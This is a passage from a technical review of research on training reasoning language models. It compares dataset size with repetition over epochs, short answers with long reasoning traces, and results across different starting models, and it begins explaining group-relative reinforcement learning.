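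Until someone does that, the practical method is the "smoke test" Wu and colleagues used to choose QwQ. They had each candidate teacher answer the same small set of questions, trained a student briefly on each set of answers, and kept the teacher whose student scored highest. In their setup, training a 32-billion-parameter student on 1,000 examples took about nine hours on an eight-GPU machine, or 72 GPU-hours per teacher.

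## More examples or more training

The OpenThinkerAgent models that had more data also trained for longer. One pass over a dataset is an epoch. During an epoch the training program takes the examples in batches and adjusts the model's weights once after each batch, and each adjustment is a step. For *N* examples, *E* epochs and batches of size *B*,

$$
\text{steps} = \frac{N \times E}{B}
$$

According to its model cards, Open Thoughts used batches of 96. Training for seven epochs takes 23 steps with 316 trajectories, 73 with 1,000 and 729 with 10,000. The run with 100,000 trajectories lasted five epochs, or about 5,200 steps (4,900 counting the 94,300 rows in the published dataset). From the smallest dataset to the largest, the number of examples grew 316-fold and the number of steps more than 200-fold, so we can't tell from the rising curve alone which of the two raised the scores.

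Too few training steps might also explain why small datasets lowered the SWE-Bench score. In a run of 23 steps, the learning rate reaches its full value only after about two. Such a short run may disrupt the model's old way of working without establishing a new one.

But more steps are not enough on their own. Raoof and colleagues expanded a dataset from 31,600 to 100,000 trajectories by adding attempts at the same tasks, which roughly tripled the amount of training, but the scores stayed flat. They also trained Qwen3-8B on two datasets of about 145 million tokens each. The first had 9,859 trajectories of at least five turns, and the second had 14,470 drawn at random. The model trained on the first scored 24.7% on the SWE-Bench sample and 10.9% on Terminal-Bench, while the model trained on the second scored 19.3% and 7.1%. With the same batch size and number of epochs, training on the first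 dataset also took about a third fewer steps.

Neither result shows how much repeating the same examples can help. Fifty epochs on 10,000 trajectories would take as many steps as five epochs on 100,000, so comparing those two runs would separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more training.

### Repeating a small dataset

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with reasoning traces in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They call the total number of steps in a run its update budget. Each batch contains one example, so the budget is the number of examples times the number of epochs. A budget of 51,200 allows one epoch on 51,200 examples or 128 epochs on 400.

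They trained three base models, Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on traces from the dataset behind the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, which cover mathematics, programming, instructions and conversation. They drew subsets of 200 to 51,200 examples, each contained in the next, at random rather than by careful selection. They used the learning rate that worked best for one epoch on the largest subset, which should have favored large datasets.

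The table shows average scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA for a budget of 51,200. The figures in brackets are the share of tokens in the training traces that the model's top prediction got right.

| Examples | Epochs | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2 (75.7) | 15.0 (76.6) | 8.4 (76.6) |
| 12,800 | 4 | 27.6 (84.1) | 25.4 (84.2) | 21.8 (88.5) |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5 (92.2) | 33.4 (91.6) | 29.1 (96.1) |
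| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5 (98.0) | 37.6 (97.7) | 25.7 (99.9) |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8 (100) | 36.2 (100) | 22.9 (100) |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4 (100) | 30.4 (100) | 12.4 (100) |

Olmo3-7B scored more than twice as high after training for 16 epochs on a sixteenth of the examples as it did after one epoch on all of them. On AIME 2024, it scored 42.3%, compared with 17.7% after the single epoch, and its pass@16 was 80.0%, compared with 46.7%.

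Repetition stops helping at different points for different models. Olmo3-7B levels off at about 16 epochs, while Qwen3-8B peaks at 16 and Qwen3-4B at 8, and both Qwen models then decline. Some of the decline may come from having too few examples, because with a fixed budget, more epochs mean a smaller dataset.

Kopiczko and colleagues propose using the bracketed figure, which they call training token accuracy, to decide when to stop training. Once it approaches 100%, the model has memorized the traces and more epochs bring no further gain. The two Qwen models peaked at 96% to 98%, so stopping slightly earlier would be better for them. The usual signal is the loss on held-out examples, but relying on it would have ended training far too soon. That loss kept rising, normally a sign of overfitting, while the benchmark scores improved.

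Repetition could also make a model forget what it knew before, so the researchers tested for this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Olmo3-7B lost some knowledge under both methods, but less from many epochs on 200 examples than from the same number of steps on new examples.

Much of the improvement came from learning to finish. The researchers cut off each answer at 30,000 tokens, and an answer that never ended counted as wrong. They give a breakdown for Olmo3-7B on GPQA, in which the overall scores are two to eight points higher than in their main results:

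| Examples | Epochs | Answers finished | Correct among finished | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 30.8 | 43.0 | 13.3 |
| 12,800 | 4 | 61.6 | 45.7 | 28.2 |
| 3,200 | 16 | 98.6 | 40.6 | 40.0 |

Most of the 27-point gain disappears if we count only finished answers. This comparison may hide some improvement in reasoning, because the few answers that the one-epoch model finished were probably to easier questions. Surprisingly, the one-epoch model had not learned to stop, even though every run in the table showed the model 51,200 end markers.

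According to Kopiczko and colleagues, why repetition works is an open problem. One interpretation they offer is the elicitation hypothesis, and their test with wrong answers fits it. After 16 epochs on traces that ended in a wrong answer, Olmo3-7B scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 37.3% after the same training on traces with correct answers.

The size of the effect may differ in other projects. A training step on one example is much noisier than a step on 96. These base models also had to learn how to end a long answer, so a starting model that can already do this has less to gain.

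### Why the size sweeps still rise

In a dataset-size sweep, the number of epochs stays roughly constant, so adding examples also adds training steps. Kopiczko and colleagues instead fix the number of steps, which means that each example is repeated fewer times as the dataset grows. Both results can be true, and one of their own experiments shows both effects.

In that experiment, Olmo3-7B was trained on mathematics traces generated by Qwen3-8B. The table starts with four runs that had a budget of 6,400 and compares two ways to quadruple that budget, adding new examples or training for more epochs. The scores are averages over the same three benchmarks.

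| First run | Score | Four times the examples | Four times the epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 examples, 1 epoch | 10.6 | 13.3 | 24.1 |
| 3,200 examples, 2 epochs | 17.3 | 18.5 | 33.3 |
| 1,600 examples, 4 epochs | 22.1 | 24.1 | 35.5 |
| 800 examples, 8 epochs | 25.4 | 33.3 | 30.1 |

More examples raised the score in every row, as in the size sweeps, but in the first three rows more epochs raised it much more. From eight epochs on, new examples were the better use of the budget. The OpenThinkerAgent runs, with five to seven epochs, are close to that crossover, so new trajectories plausibly contributed to the rise, though how much is unknown.

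The effect of adding examples also depends on the teacher model. When the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote the traces, quadrupling the number of examples changed the score by less than two points in either direction at every number of epochs, though repeating the examples still helped.

Kopiczko and colleagues point out that LIMO was trained for 15 epochs and s1 for five, while Olmo 3 was trained for two epochs on more than two million examples. Some of the success that Ye and colleagues attribute to selecting LIMO's problems may therefore come from repeating them.

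### Long traces or a larger model

Training steps also differ in how much compute they need. The compute for a training run grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and a reasoning trace is 5 to 20 times as long as an ordinary answer. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same compute would produce better results if a developer used it to train a larger model on short answers.

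Their teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answered 1.3 million general questions twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for one epoch, either on the short answers or on the long traces. The questions, the teacher and the number of training steps were the same, so only the form of the answers differed. Three language models graded the students' answers by majority vote. The table gives the average scores of the larger students, with the short-answer student first in each pair.

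| Tasks | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, open-ended | 52.2 / 64.7 | 56.4 / 70.4 | 66.1 / 74.2 |
| General, multiple-choice | 72.0 / 75.6 | 79.1 / 84.2 | 82.3 / 90.4 |
| Mathematics, open-ended | 39.9 / 55.4 | 45.0 / 66.3 | 53.6 / 74.7 |
| Mathematics, multiple-choice | 60.3 / 70.9 | 63.9 / 85.7 | 76.2 / 90.9 |

Students trained on long traces beat students of the same size trained on short answers in every comparison in the table, but short answers usually give better results for the same training compute. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on short answers roughly matched a 3-billion-parameter student trained on long traces, with a fifth of the training compute. Doubling the size of the short-answer student roughly doubles the compute, so a 14-billion-parameter version should still need less than half as much as the 3-billion-parameter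 long-trace student. The 14-billion-parameter student came within two points of the long-trace student on open-ended mathematics and beat it on the other three kinds of task.

At 7 billion parameters or more, however, Boizard and colleagues found that reasoning students gave the best accuracy for their compute on open-ended tasks. But reasoning traces are 5 to 20 times as long as short answers, so training a 7-billion-parameter student on them takes about as much compute as training a 35- to 140-billion-parameter student on short answers. No short-answer student they tested reached the same scores, though the largest student in the experiment had 14 billion parameters, and a larger one might.

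Answering questions also takes compute, and a deployed model may answer millions of them. The reasoning students wrote about 7 times as much as short-answer students on open-ended tasks and 10 to 15 times as much on multiple-choice ones. Small reasoning students were especially inefficient because they failed more often, and wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as correct ones. Cutting off long answers didn't help because the loss of accuracy cancelled out the compute saved.

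A larger model trained on short answers is therefore the better choice for multiple-choice work, or when the alternative is a reasoning model with fewer than 7 billion parameters. It also answers faster. Training on long reasoning traces makes more sense for open-ended problems, particularly when the available hardware can't fit a larger model.

Developers can also combine short answers with long traces. Training on short answers for the first 75% of examples and long traces for the remaining 25% captured most of the gain in accuracy. Shuffling them together, with long traces making up as much as half of the examples, improved mathematics scores while keeping answers short. A quarter of this dataset is still about 325,000 traces, so the result doesn't support training on a few hundred. The subject of the traces also mattered. A 3-billion-parameter student trained on only 300,000 mathematics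 traces scored 57.5% on open-ended mathematics, two points more than with 1.3 million general traces, but its score on general open-ended tasks fell to 48.6%.

An earlier version of *When Does Reasoning Matter?* (2025) put more emphasis on how often reasoning students matched much larger ones, though it already reported that short answers took less compute for a given accuracy. Training for one epoch may also put long traces at a disadvantage. If repeating examples works for these students as it did for Olmo3-7B, training on fewer traces for more epochs could give the same accuracy with less compute.

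### A theory of selected data

Kopiczko and colleagues chose their small datasets at random, whereas s1 and LIMO relied on selected examples. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) derives, for a much simpler kind of model, the conditions under which a selected subset should beat the full dataset.

In their model, an example is a list *x* of *d* random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. The correct label is the sign of *x*·*w*\*, where *w*\* is a fixed direction. A "generator" labels the training data using a different direction, *w*<sub>g</sub>, so its labels are wrong wherever the sign of *x*·*w*<sub>g</sub> differs from the sign of *x*·*w*\*. An imperfect selector uses a third direction, *w*<sub>o</sub>. It classes an example as hard if *x*·*w*<sub>o</sub> is close to zero, which puts the example near the selector's dividing line, and as easy otherwise.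 It then keeps only the hard examples or only the easy ones. In a stricter version, it also discards examples whose labels differ from the sign of *x*·*w*<sub>o</sub>. A linear classifier then trains on the remaining examples.

Three cosines describe the situation: ρ, between *w*<sub>g</sub> and *w*\*, measures the quality of the labels; ρ\*, between *w*<sub>o</sub> and *w*\*, measures the quality of the selector; and ρ<sub>g</sub>, between *w*<sub>o</sub> and *w*<sub>g</sub>, measures how far the selector agrees with the labels. As the number of examples *n* and the dimension *d* grow in a fixed ratio, the classifier's error rate on new examples approaches

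$$
E_{\text{test}} \to \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{|m_0|}{\sqrt{\nu_0}}\right)
$$

Up to a common factor, *m*₀ is the part of the learned classifier that points in the true direction, and √ν₀ is the classifier's total length, including noise. Their ratio is the cosine of the angle between the learned and true directions. A ratio of 0.90 gives an error rate of 14.4%, and 0.99 gives 4.5%. Both *m*₀ and ν₀ depend on the three cosines, the ratio *d*/*n*, the share of examples kept and the selection rule. Discarding examples helps if it reduces the noise by a larger proportion than the signal.

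Dohmatob and colleagues calculate the error for four cases, with few or many examples and with perfect or flawed labels. The full dataset does best in three of them. A small set of hard examples does better only in the fourth, where examples are plentiful relative to the dimension and the labels are correct. A developer who must discard a fixed share of a plentiful dataset, and has an excellent selector, should keep the hard examples if the labels are excellent and the easy ones if they are flawed. Hard examples show precisely where the dividing line is, but a flawed generator is most likely to mislabel examples near that line.

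The formula agreed with simulations to within 5% in all 15 settings tested. However, the settings stated for the four-case comparison can't all be right. If the labels are perfect, ρ<sub>g</sub> and ρ\* must be equal, but Dohmatob and colleagues give them as 0.5 and 1.

They also compared keeping easy examples with keeping hard ones on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labeled photographs. An image model trained on some or all of the collection labeled the photographs and selected which to keep. Keeping easy photographs worked better when that model had trained on 160,000 of them, and keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on all 1.2 million. The researchers held the number of training steps constant, so training made more passes through smaller subsets. Any advantage of a subset over the full collection could therefore come partly from repetition.

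The application to language models is much weaker. Dohmatob and colleagues argue that s1 and LIMO succeeded with few examples because their starting model was already strong at most AIME problems. For the hardest problems, where that model was weak, they cite scores that rise from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. As their main evidence that less is more, they cite s1 outscoring a model trained on the full pool of 59,000 examples, but it did so only with budget forcing.

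They also treat the starting model as the generator. But in their theory, the generator is whatever labels the training data, which for s1 and LIMO was mainly Gemini, R1 and other strong models. Applied consistently, the theory would make the teacher's accuracy the deciding factor, not the student's. Even then, a wrong label counts as misleading information in the theory, while Olmo3-7B learned about as much from traces with wrong answers as from correct ones.

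The linear classifier is also trained from scratch, so the theory has no counterpart to the pretraining on which the elicitation hypothesis depends. And because a formula gives the classifier's best weights directly, the theory has no variable for the number of epochs and can't predict that 3,200 random examples seen 16 times will beat 51,200 seen once.

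## The same data on different starting models

The elicitation hypothesis predicts that a small training set will help only models that already have most of the relevant ability. A model without that ability would need far more data, because SFT would have to teach it.

Before reasoning models appeared, *LIMA* (2023) had already proposed that a pretrained model has learned most of what it needs and lacks only the right style of answer. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested this theory by training Llama 3 8B on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 examples of a specific task, such as school mathematics. The task-specific examples gave much better results on those tasks, so 1,000 examples can evidently teach a model more than style.

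The hypothesis is hard to test because it can explain almost any result after the fact. If a model improves, one can say the ability was latent, and if it doesn't, that the ability was missing. A real test needs evidence about the model from outside the training run.

### One dataset, several models

In February 2025 the software company Red Hat trained three other models on LIMO's roughly 800 examples. Phi-4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model, improved significantly, but Llama and IBM's Granite did not improve much. Red Hat concluded that the method is "very model-dependent" and that Qwen2.5-32B had done well in the LIMO paper because it was already strong in mathematics. Red Hat's post gives no scores. The Llama and Granite models in this series of experiments also had only 8 billion parameters, so either size or pretraining could explain the difference.

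Red Hat also had Phi-4 write its own solutions to the LIMO problems, and it solved about half of them. Training Phi-4 on its own correct solutions did not change its AIME score. LIMO's solutions were two to three times as long, so the benefit of training on LIMO probably came from its solutions and not from its questions.

In the same series, Red Hat also trained the two smaller models on a larger dataset, Bespoke Labs' traces from R1. The models began to imitate R1's way of reasoning, but their benchmark scores still did not improve. Yet DeepSeek's distilled model based on Llama-3.1-8B reached 50.4% on AIME 2024 after training on 800,000 examples. A model of this size can therefore learn to solve such problems, but apparently not from a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

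Two other groups trained Qwen models of different sizes on the 1,000 R1 traces used to train s1.1. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) used the 32-billion-parameter model from the s1 paper. *Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used two smaller ones.

| Starting model | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after |
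|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 23.3 | 60.0 | 83.4 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10.0 | 10.0 | 69.8 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.7 | 26.7 | 83.6 | 84.4 |

Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had nearly the same scores before training, but only the larger model gained much. A model's benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how much a small dataset will improve it. The training also differed. Ward and colleagues made five passes over the data and adjusted all the weights, while Liu and colleagues made three passes and trained only a small set of added weights. Training only added weights is unlikely to explain the result alone, because the 32-billion-parameter model's AIME score still rose to 50.0% when Ward and colleagues trained it that way.

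In their experiment with correct and wrong traces, Yu and colleagues compared model families at similar sizes. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started within three points of each other on five mathematics benchmarks. Training on the same correct traces raised Qwen's average by 19.1 points and Llama's by 11.7. The teacher was also a Qwen model, which may have made its text easier for the Qwen student to learn.

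### Does curation matter less for stronger models?

Huang and Guo (2025), in *Input-Time Scaling*, compared LIMO with an almost unfiltered random sample of 1,000 mathematics examples from OpenThoughts3. They trained eight models from the Qwen2.5, R1-Distill and Llama families on each set. Models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters did as well or better with LIMO. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct did better with the random sample, scoring 63.7% against 61.0% with LIMO on AIME 2024, 50.0% against 40.0% on AIME 2025, and 66.7% against 53.5% on GPQA Diamond.

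They conclude that careful curation helps weaker models, while capable ones reach higher scores with less filtered data. But the teacher may explain part of the difference, because QwQ-32B generated the OpenThoughts3 traces and was a better teacher than R1 for Qwen students in two other projects. "Low quality" is also a harsh description of a dataset whose question sources and filters Guha and colleagues had tested extensively. The comparison shows that a strong 32-billion-parameter student doesn't require LIMO's laborious selection of problems and solutions, but not how much curation matters when the teacher is the same.

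Most of Huang and Guo's experiments also added an invented character description to each question, often an irrelevant one. Student models did best when the descriptions were in both training and testing, and the best combination reached 76.7% on AIME 2024 and 70.0% on AIME 2025. In this setting, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the average score by 15%. Huang and Guo take this as evidence that more data can hurt, but they describe every run as 240 steps with 48 examples each, or more than 11 passes over 1,000 examples but less than one pass over 15,000. Kopiczko and colleagues' results on repetition would predict a lower score for the larger set under those conditions.

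### Trace length and the size of the student

Small students may have particular trouble with long traces. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), Yuetai Li and colleagues found that small models often learned more from short solutions, or from a smaller teacher's solutions, than from a strong teacher's long traces. They suggest that a small student learns best from text close to what it would write itself. As a remedy, they mixed long traces with short ones, or a large teacher's solutions with a smaller teacher's.

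*MI-Distillation* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5 students of three sizes. On MATH-500, the students with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, while the 7-billion-parameter student did slightly better with long traces. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short solutions to 7,500 problems and QwQ-32B wrote long traces for them, and the researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models on this data.

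| Training data | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-3B, average of seven | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B, average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short solutions | 62.2 | 37.8 | 51.4 | 30.7 |
| Long traces | 54.1 | 32.3 | 45.3 | 27.7 |
| Four short to one long | 57.4 | 34.6 | 44.6 | 28.6 |
| Teachers of different sizes | 63.0 | 39.1 | 52.9 | 31.5 |
| MI-Distillation | 66.2 | 40.2 | 54.6 | 32.9 |

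The "MI" stands for model interpolation. Lan and colleagues averaged the weights of the two teachers, which are both variants of Qwen2.5-32B:

$$
\Theta_\lambda = \lambda\,\Theta_{\text{instruct}} + (1-\lambda)\,\Theta_{\text{reasoning}}
$$

Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary teacher, and setting it to 0 gives the reasoning teacher. Values in between give teachers whose solutions have intermediate lengths. The researchers generated solutions at five values of λ, discarded the wrong ones, and scored the rest by how much of their new information the student could learn. A token counts as informative if the student gives it a low probability, and as learnable if the student ranks few other tokens above it. The Qwen student scored 66.2% on MATH-500 when trained on the best-scoring solution to each problem, compared with 63.3% when trained on solutions chosen at random from the same pool.

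These results seem to contradict Boizard and colleagues, whose 3-billion-parameter student did better in mathematics with long traces than with short answers. But that study used 1.3 million examples, about 170 times as many, and started from base models. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, trained on 800,000 examples, reached 83.9% on MATH-500. These results suggest that small models can learn from long traces but need many more of them. Lan and colleagues also capped answers at 8,192 tokens, so a student that had learned to reason at length but not when to stop would lose points. A direct test would be to train the same 3-billion-parameter model on increasing numbers of long and short solutions and look for the number at which the long ones start to give better results.

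Lan and colleagues looked for a cause in the gradients, the adjustments that each example calls for in the student's weights. For a gradient matrix with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure its strength in different directions, they calculated the total strength and the "effective rank":

$$
\lVert G \rVert_* = \sum_k \sigma_k, \qquad \text{ERank}(G) = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\lVert G \rVert_*}
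$$

Long traces produced stronger gradients than short solutions at every student size. From 3 billion parameters upwards, the gradients also had a lower effective rank, meaning they were concentrated in fewer directions. A matrix with two equal singular values has an effective rank of 2, which falls to 1.2 if one of them holds 95% of the total. The researchers interpret the concentration as a sign that larger students can turn a long trace into a coherent update. This doesn't quite fit the results, because the concentration was already clear at 3 billion parameters, where long traces still gave worse scores.

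### Evidence from inside the models

If training only brings out existing abilities, a small change to the model's weights might be enough. Ward and colleagues tested this with a "rank-1 LoRA", which leaves each weight matrix *W* frozen and adds the product of two trained lists of numbers:

$$
W' = W + a\,b^{\top}
$$

For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 25 million numbers, while this method adjusts 10,000. When it was applied to every layer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the number of trained parameters was less than 0.03% of the model's total. On the s1.1 traces, it recovered 73% of full fine-tuning's gain on AIME 2024 (8 additional problems solved, compared with 11), 86% on MATH-500 and 90% on GPQA Diamond.

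Some of the added components responded to recognizable features of the text, such as the word "Wait". Ward and colleagues amplified these components to try to show that they cause the reasoning behavior, but the results were inconclusive. Also, 0.03% of 32 billion parameters is still close to 10 million, about as many as there are tokens in the training set, which leaves plenty of room for the model to learn something new.

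*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went much further, but with RL. Training just 13 numbers, each of which scales a fixed, randomly chosen change to the weights, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%. That is two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion parameters. Thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes, far too little to store methods for solving contest problems, so the model must already have had most of what it used. Morris and colleagues suggest that the training may mainly have taught the model to write longer answers.

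SFT on ready-made answers worked much less well than RL at this scale. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, training 13 parameters raised the model's score from 76% to 91% with RL and to 83% with SFT. The 76% baseline is doubtful, since another table in the paper lists the same untrained model at 88.2%. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL. Morris and colleagues argue that SFT makes a model absorb every detail of a given text, including irrelevant ones, whereas a reward indicates only what matters. If so, a large update after SFT does not prove that the model lacked the ability beforehand.

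Other researchers add a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal activity while it writes, without changing its weights. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that one trained vector at a single layer often recovers a substantial share of the gain from full fine-tuning with RL. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found a direction in a base model's activity that is linked to backtracking, the habit of abandoning a step and going back. Adding a vector in this direction made the reasoning model backtrack but had no such effect on the base model. The base model already had the representation, so training had at least to connect it to a new behavior.

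Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of training methods in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They tried to reproduce a reasoning model's performance by adding 5 to 15 steering vectors to its base model, each for one kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result. The base model generates the text, and the reasoning model processes the same text in parallel. Where the two would choose different next tokens, a classifier uses the reasoning model's internal state to identify the kind of step it is about to take. The software then adds the matching vector to the base model, which generates the next token.

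The table shows the results on MATH-500 for three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model's score | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

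Across three mathematics benchmarks, steering recovered an average of 76% of the gap for four RL-trained models and about 8% for four distilled models. (Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for the distilled models, which matches the published results only if QwQ is included.) They conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while distillation teaches it new ones. Steering recovered almost nothing for the distilled models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters and more for those with 14 and 32 billion, perhaps because larger base models already know more of the teacher's steps.

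This is inconclusive evidence against the elicitation hypothesis for large-scale distillation. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that they may have failed to find the right vectors for the distilled models. The method also relies on the reasoning model at every token to decide when to steer, so even a high recovery does not mean that the base model could reason well by itself.

Ward and colleagues' result suggests the opposite, but their student was trained on 1,000 examples, while DeepSeek's were trained on 800,000. Both findings would make sense if a thousand traces mostly bring out existing skills and several hundred thousand also add new ones. Applying Venhoff and colleagues' method to s1.1 would test this. If the explanation is right, steering should recover much more of the gap than it did for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

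### What the starting model has already seen

A likely source of the latent ability is the developer's own training data. Ye and colleagues note that Llama 2 was pretrained on 1.8 trillion tokens in total, while Llama 3 used 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone. If recent base models were already trained on large numbers of worked solutions, or even reasoning traces, then a group that adds 1,000 more is supplying only the last part of a much larger body of training data. This would be consistent with the elicitation hypothesis, but a count of the data needed for reasoning would have to include the earlier examples.

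Two studies that varied pretraining support this account. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) found that a model pretrained with reasoning data gained the most from a later, extensive round of SFT. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used small models that predict moves in a game and found that, at a given model size, better pretraining led to better results after SFT.

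For most language models outsiders can't check what the pretraining contained. An exception is MobileLLM-R1, a series of Meta models with 140 to 950 million parameters. Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MobileLLM-R1*, list every dataset and its share of each training stage:

- Pretraining had two phases of 2 trillion tokens. Mathematical sources rose from about 9% of the first phase to 36% of the second, which also added collections made specifically for reasoning. At the stated proportions, the second phase went through one mathematics collection, OpenWebMath, about 37 times.
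- Mid-training, a shorter stage with more selective data, had two phases of 100 billion tokens. In the second, mathematics and code made up at least 87% of the mixture, and about 1% came from the training questions of benchmarks such as GSM8K. The model also learned to match the token probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so distillation in the older sense had begun before any SFT.
- SFT used 866,000 general examples and then 6.2 million reasoning examples, with four passes over the latter.

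The finished 950-million-parameter model scored 74.0% on MATH-500 and 15.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 73.0% and 11.3% for the somewhat smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The researchers present this as evidence against the belief that reasoning requires massive training data, because Qwen3 was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens and their model on 4.2 trillion. The reduction is only in pretraining data, and their set of reasoning examples is more than four times as large as the 1.4 million in the largest reproduction described earlier.

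They also trained several starting models for one pass on the same 6.2 million reasoning examples:

| Starting model | Parameters | MATH-500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M-Instruct | 135 million | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| MobileLLM-R1-140M | 140 million | 4.8 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| SmolLM2-360M-Instruct | 362 million | 5.2 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| MobileLLM-R1-360M | 359 million | 19.2 | 23.8 | 4.0 |
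| MobileLLM-R1-950M | 949 million | 57.8 | 68.5 | 13.7 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 1.48 billion | 53.0 | 58.8 | 11.4 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct | 1.71 billion | 41.4 | 50.5 | 7.4 |

Millions of reasoning traces could not make up for a starting model that was too small or poorly prepared by its earlier training. Of two models with about 360 million parameters, the one with more mathematics in its earlier training scored nearly four times as high on MATH-500. The same examples raised SmolLM2's score by 22 points at 1.7 billion parameters, but by less than two at 360 million.

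The effect of the traces could also be narrow. The 950-million-parameter model scored 0.0% on LiveCodeBench after training only on the mathematics traces, although its base model had solved 46.3% of HumanEval, an easier test of writing short programs. Adding the programming and science traces raised the LiveCodeBench score to 13.7%.

### The dependence on Qwen

All eight single training runs compared earlier started from Qwen2.5 models, as did four of DeepSeek's six student models. Qwen2.5 is a practical choice because Alibaba released it in sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, so a group can develop a recipe on a small model and then apply it to a larger one. The models are also strong in mathematics before further training, and a group that uses the same starting model as earlier groups can compare its scores with theirs.

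The evidence for small datasets is much less varied than the number of papers suggests. Ten successful projects with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct repeat a finding about one model, and they can't show whether another model would respond the same way. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. They suggest the cause could be differences in architecture or pretraining, including earlier exposure to similar problems. Alibaba has not published Qwen's pretraining data, so outsiders can't determine how many reasoning traces, or even test questions, it contained.

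The effect also appears in models other than Qwen. Phi-4 improved with LIMO's 800 examples, and Olmo3-7B did well after repeated passes over a few thousand randomly chosen traces. Because the Allen Institute publishes Olmo's training data, researchers can search it for similar traces. They could also mid-train two copies of a model like Olmo, adding a known number of traces to only one, and then train both on the same 1,000 examples. If only the copy with the added traces improved much, that would show that the effect of the 1,000 examples depends on the earlier traces.

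## Imitating a teacher compared with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs questions with checkable answers but no worked solutions, because the model writes its own during training. The size of an RL dataset is therefore the number of questions, not the number of traces the model learns from. A model trained on 8,000 questions may write hundreds of thousands of traces.

### One question, four attempts

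Suppose the question is how many positive divisors 36 has, and the model writes four attempts that end in 9, 8, 9 and 9. A program compares each with the known answer, 9, and assigns rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 1. With a mean reward of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43, DeepSeek's group-relative method gives each correct attempt an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. The values depend on how many attempts succeed:

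| Correct attempts out of four | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

In reinforcement learning, a correct answer changes the model more when the model rarely solves the question. The model learns as little from questions it always solves as from questions it never solves.

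The update then makes the tokens of an attempt more or less likely, according to its advantage. To keep each update small, the algorithm maximizes

$$
\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}
$$

where *A*<sub>i</sub> is the attempt's advantage and ρ compares the new probability with the one before the update. With ε = 0.2, a token in a correct attempt that had a probability of 0.10 brings no further benefit once it passes 0.12. DeepSeek also subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

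### DeepSeek's own comparison

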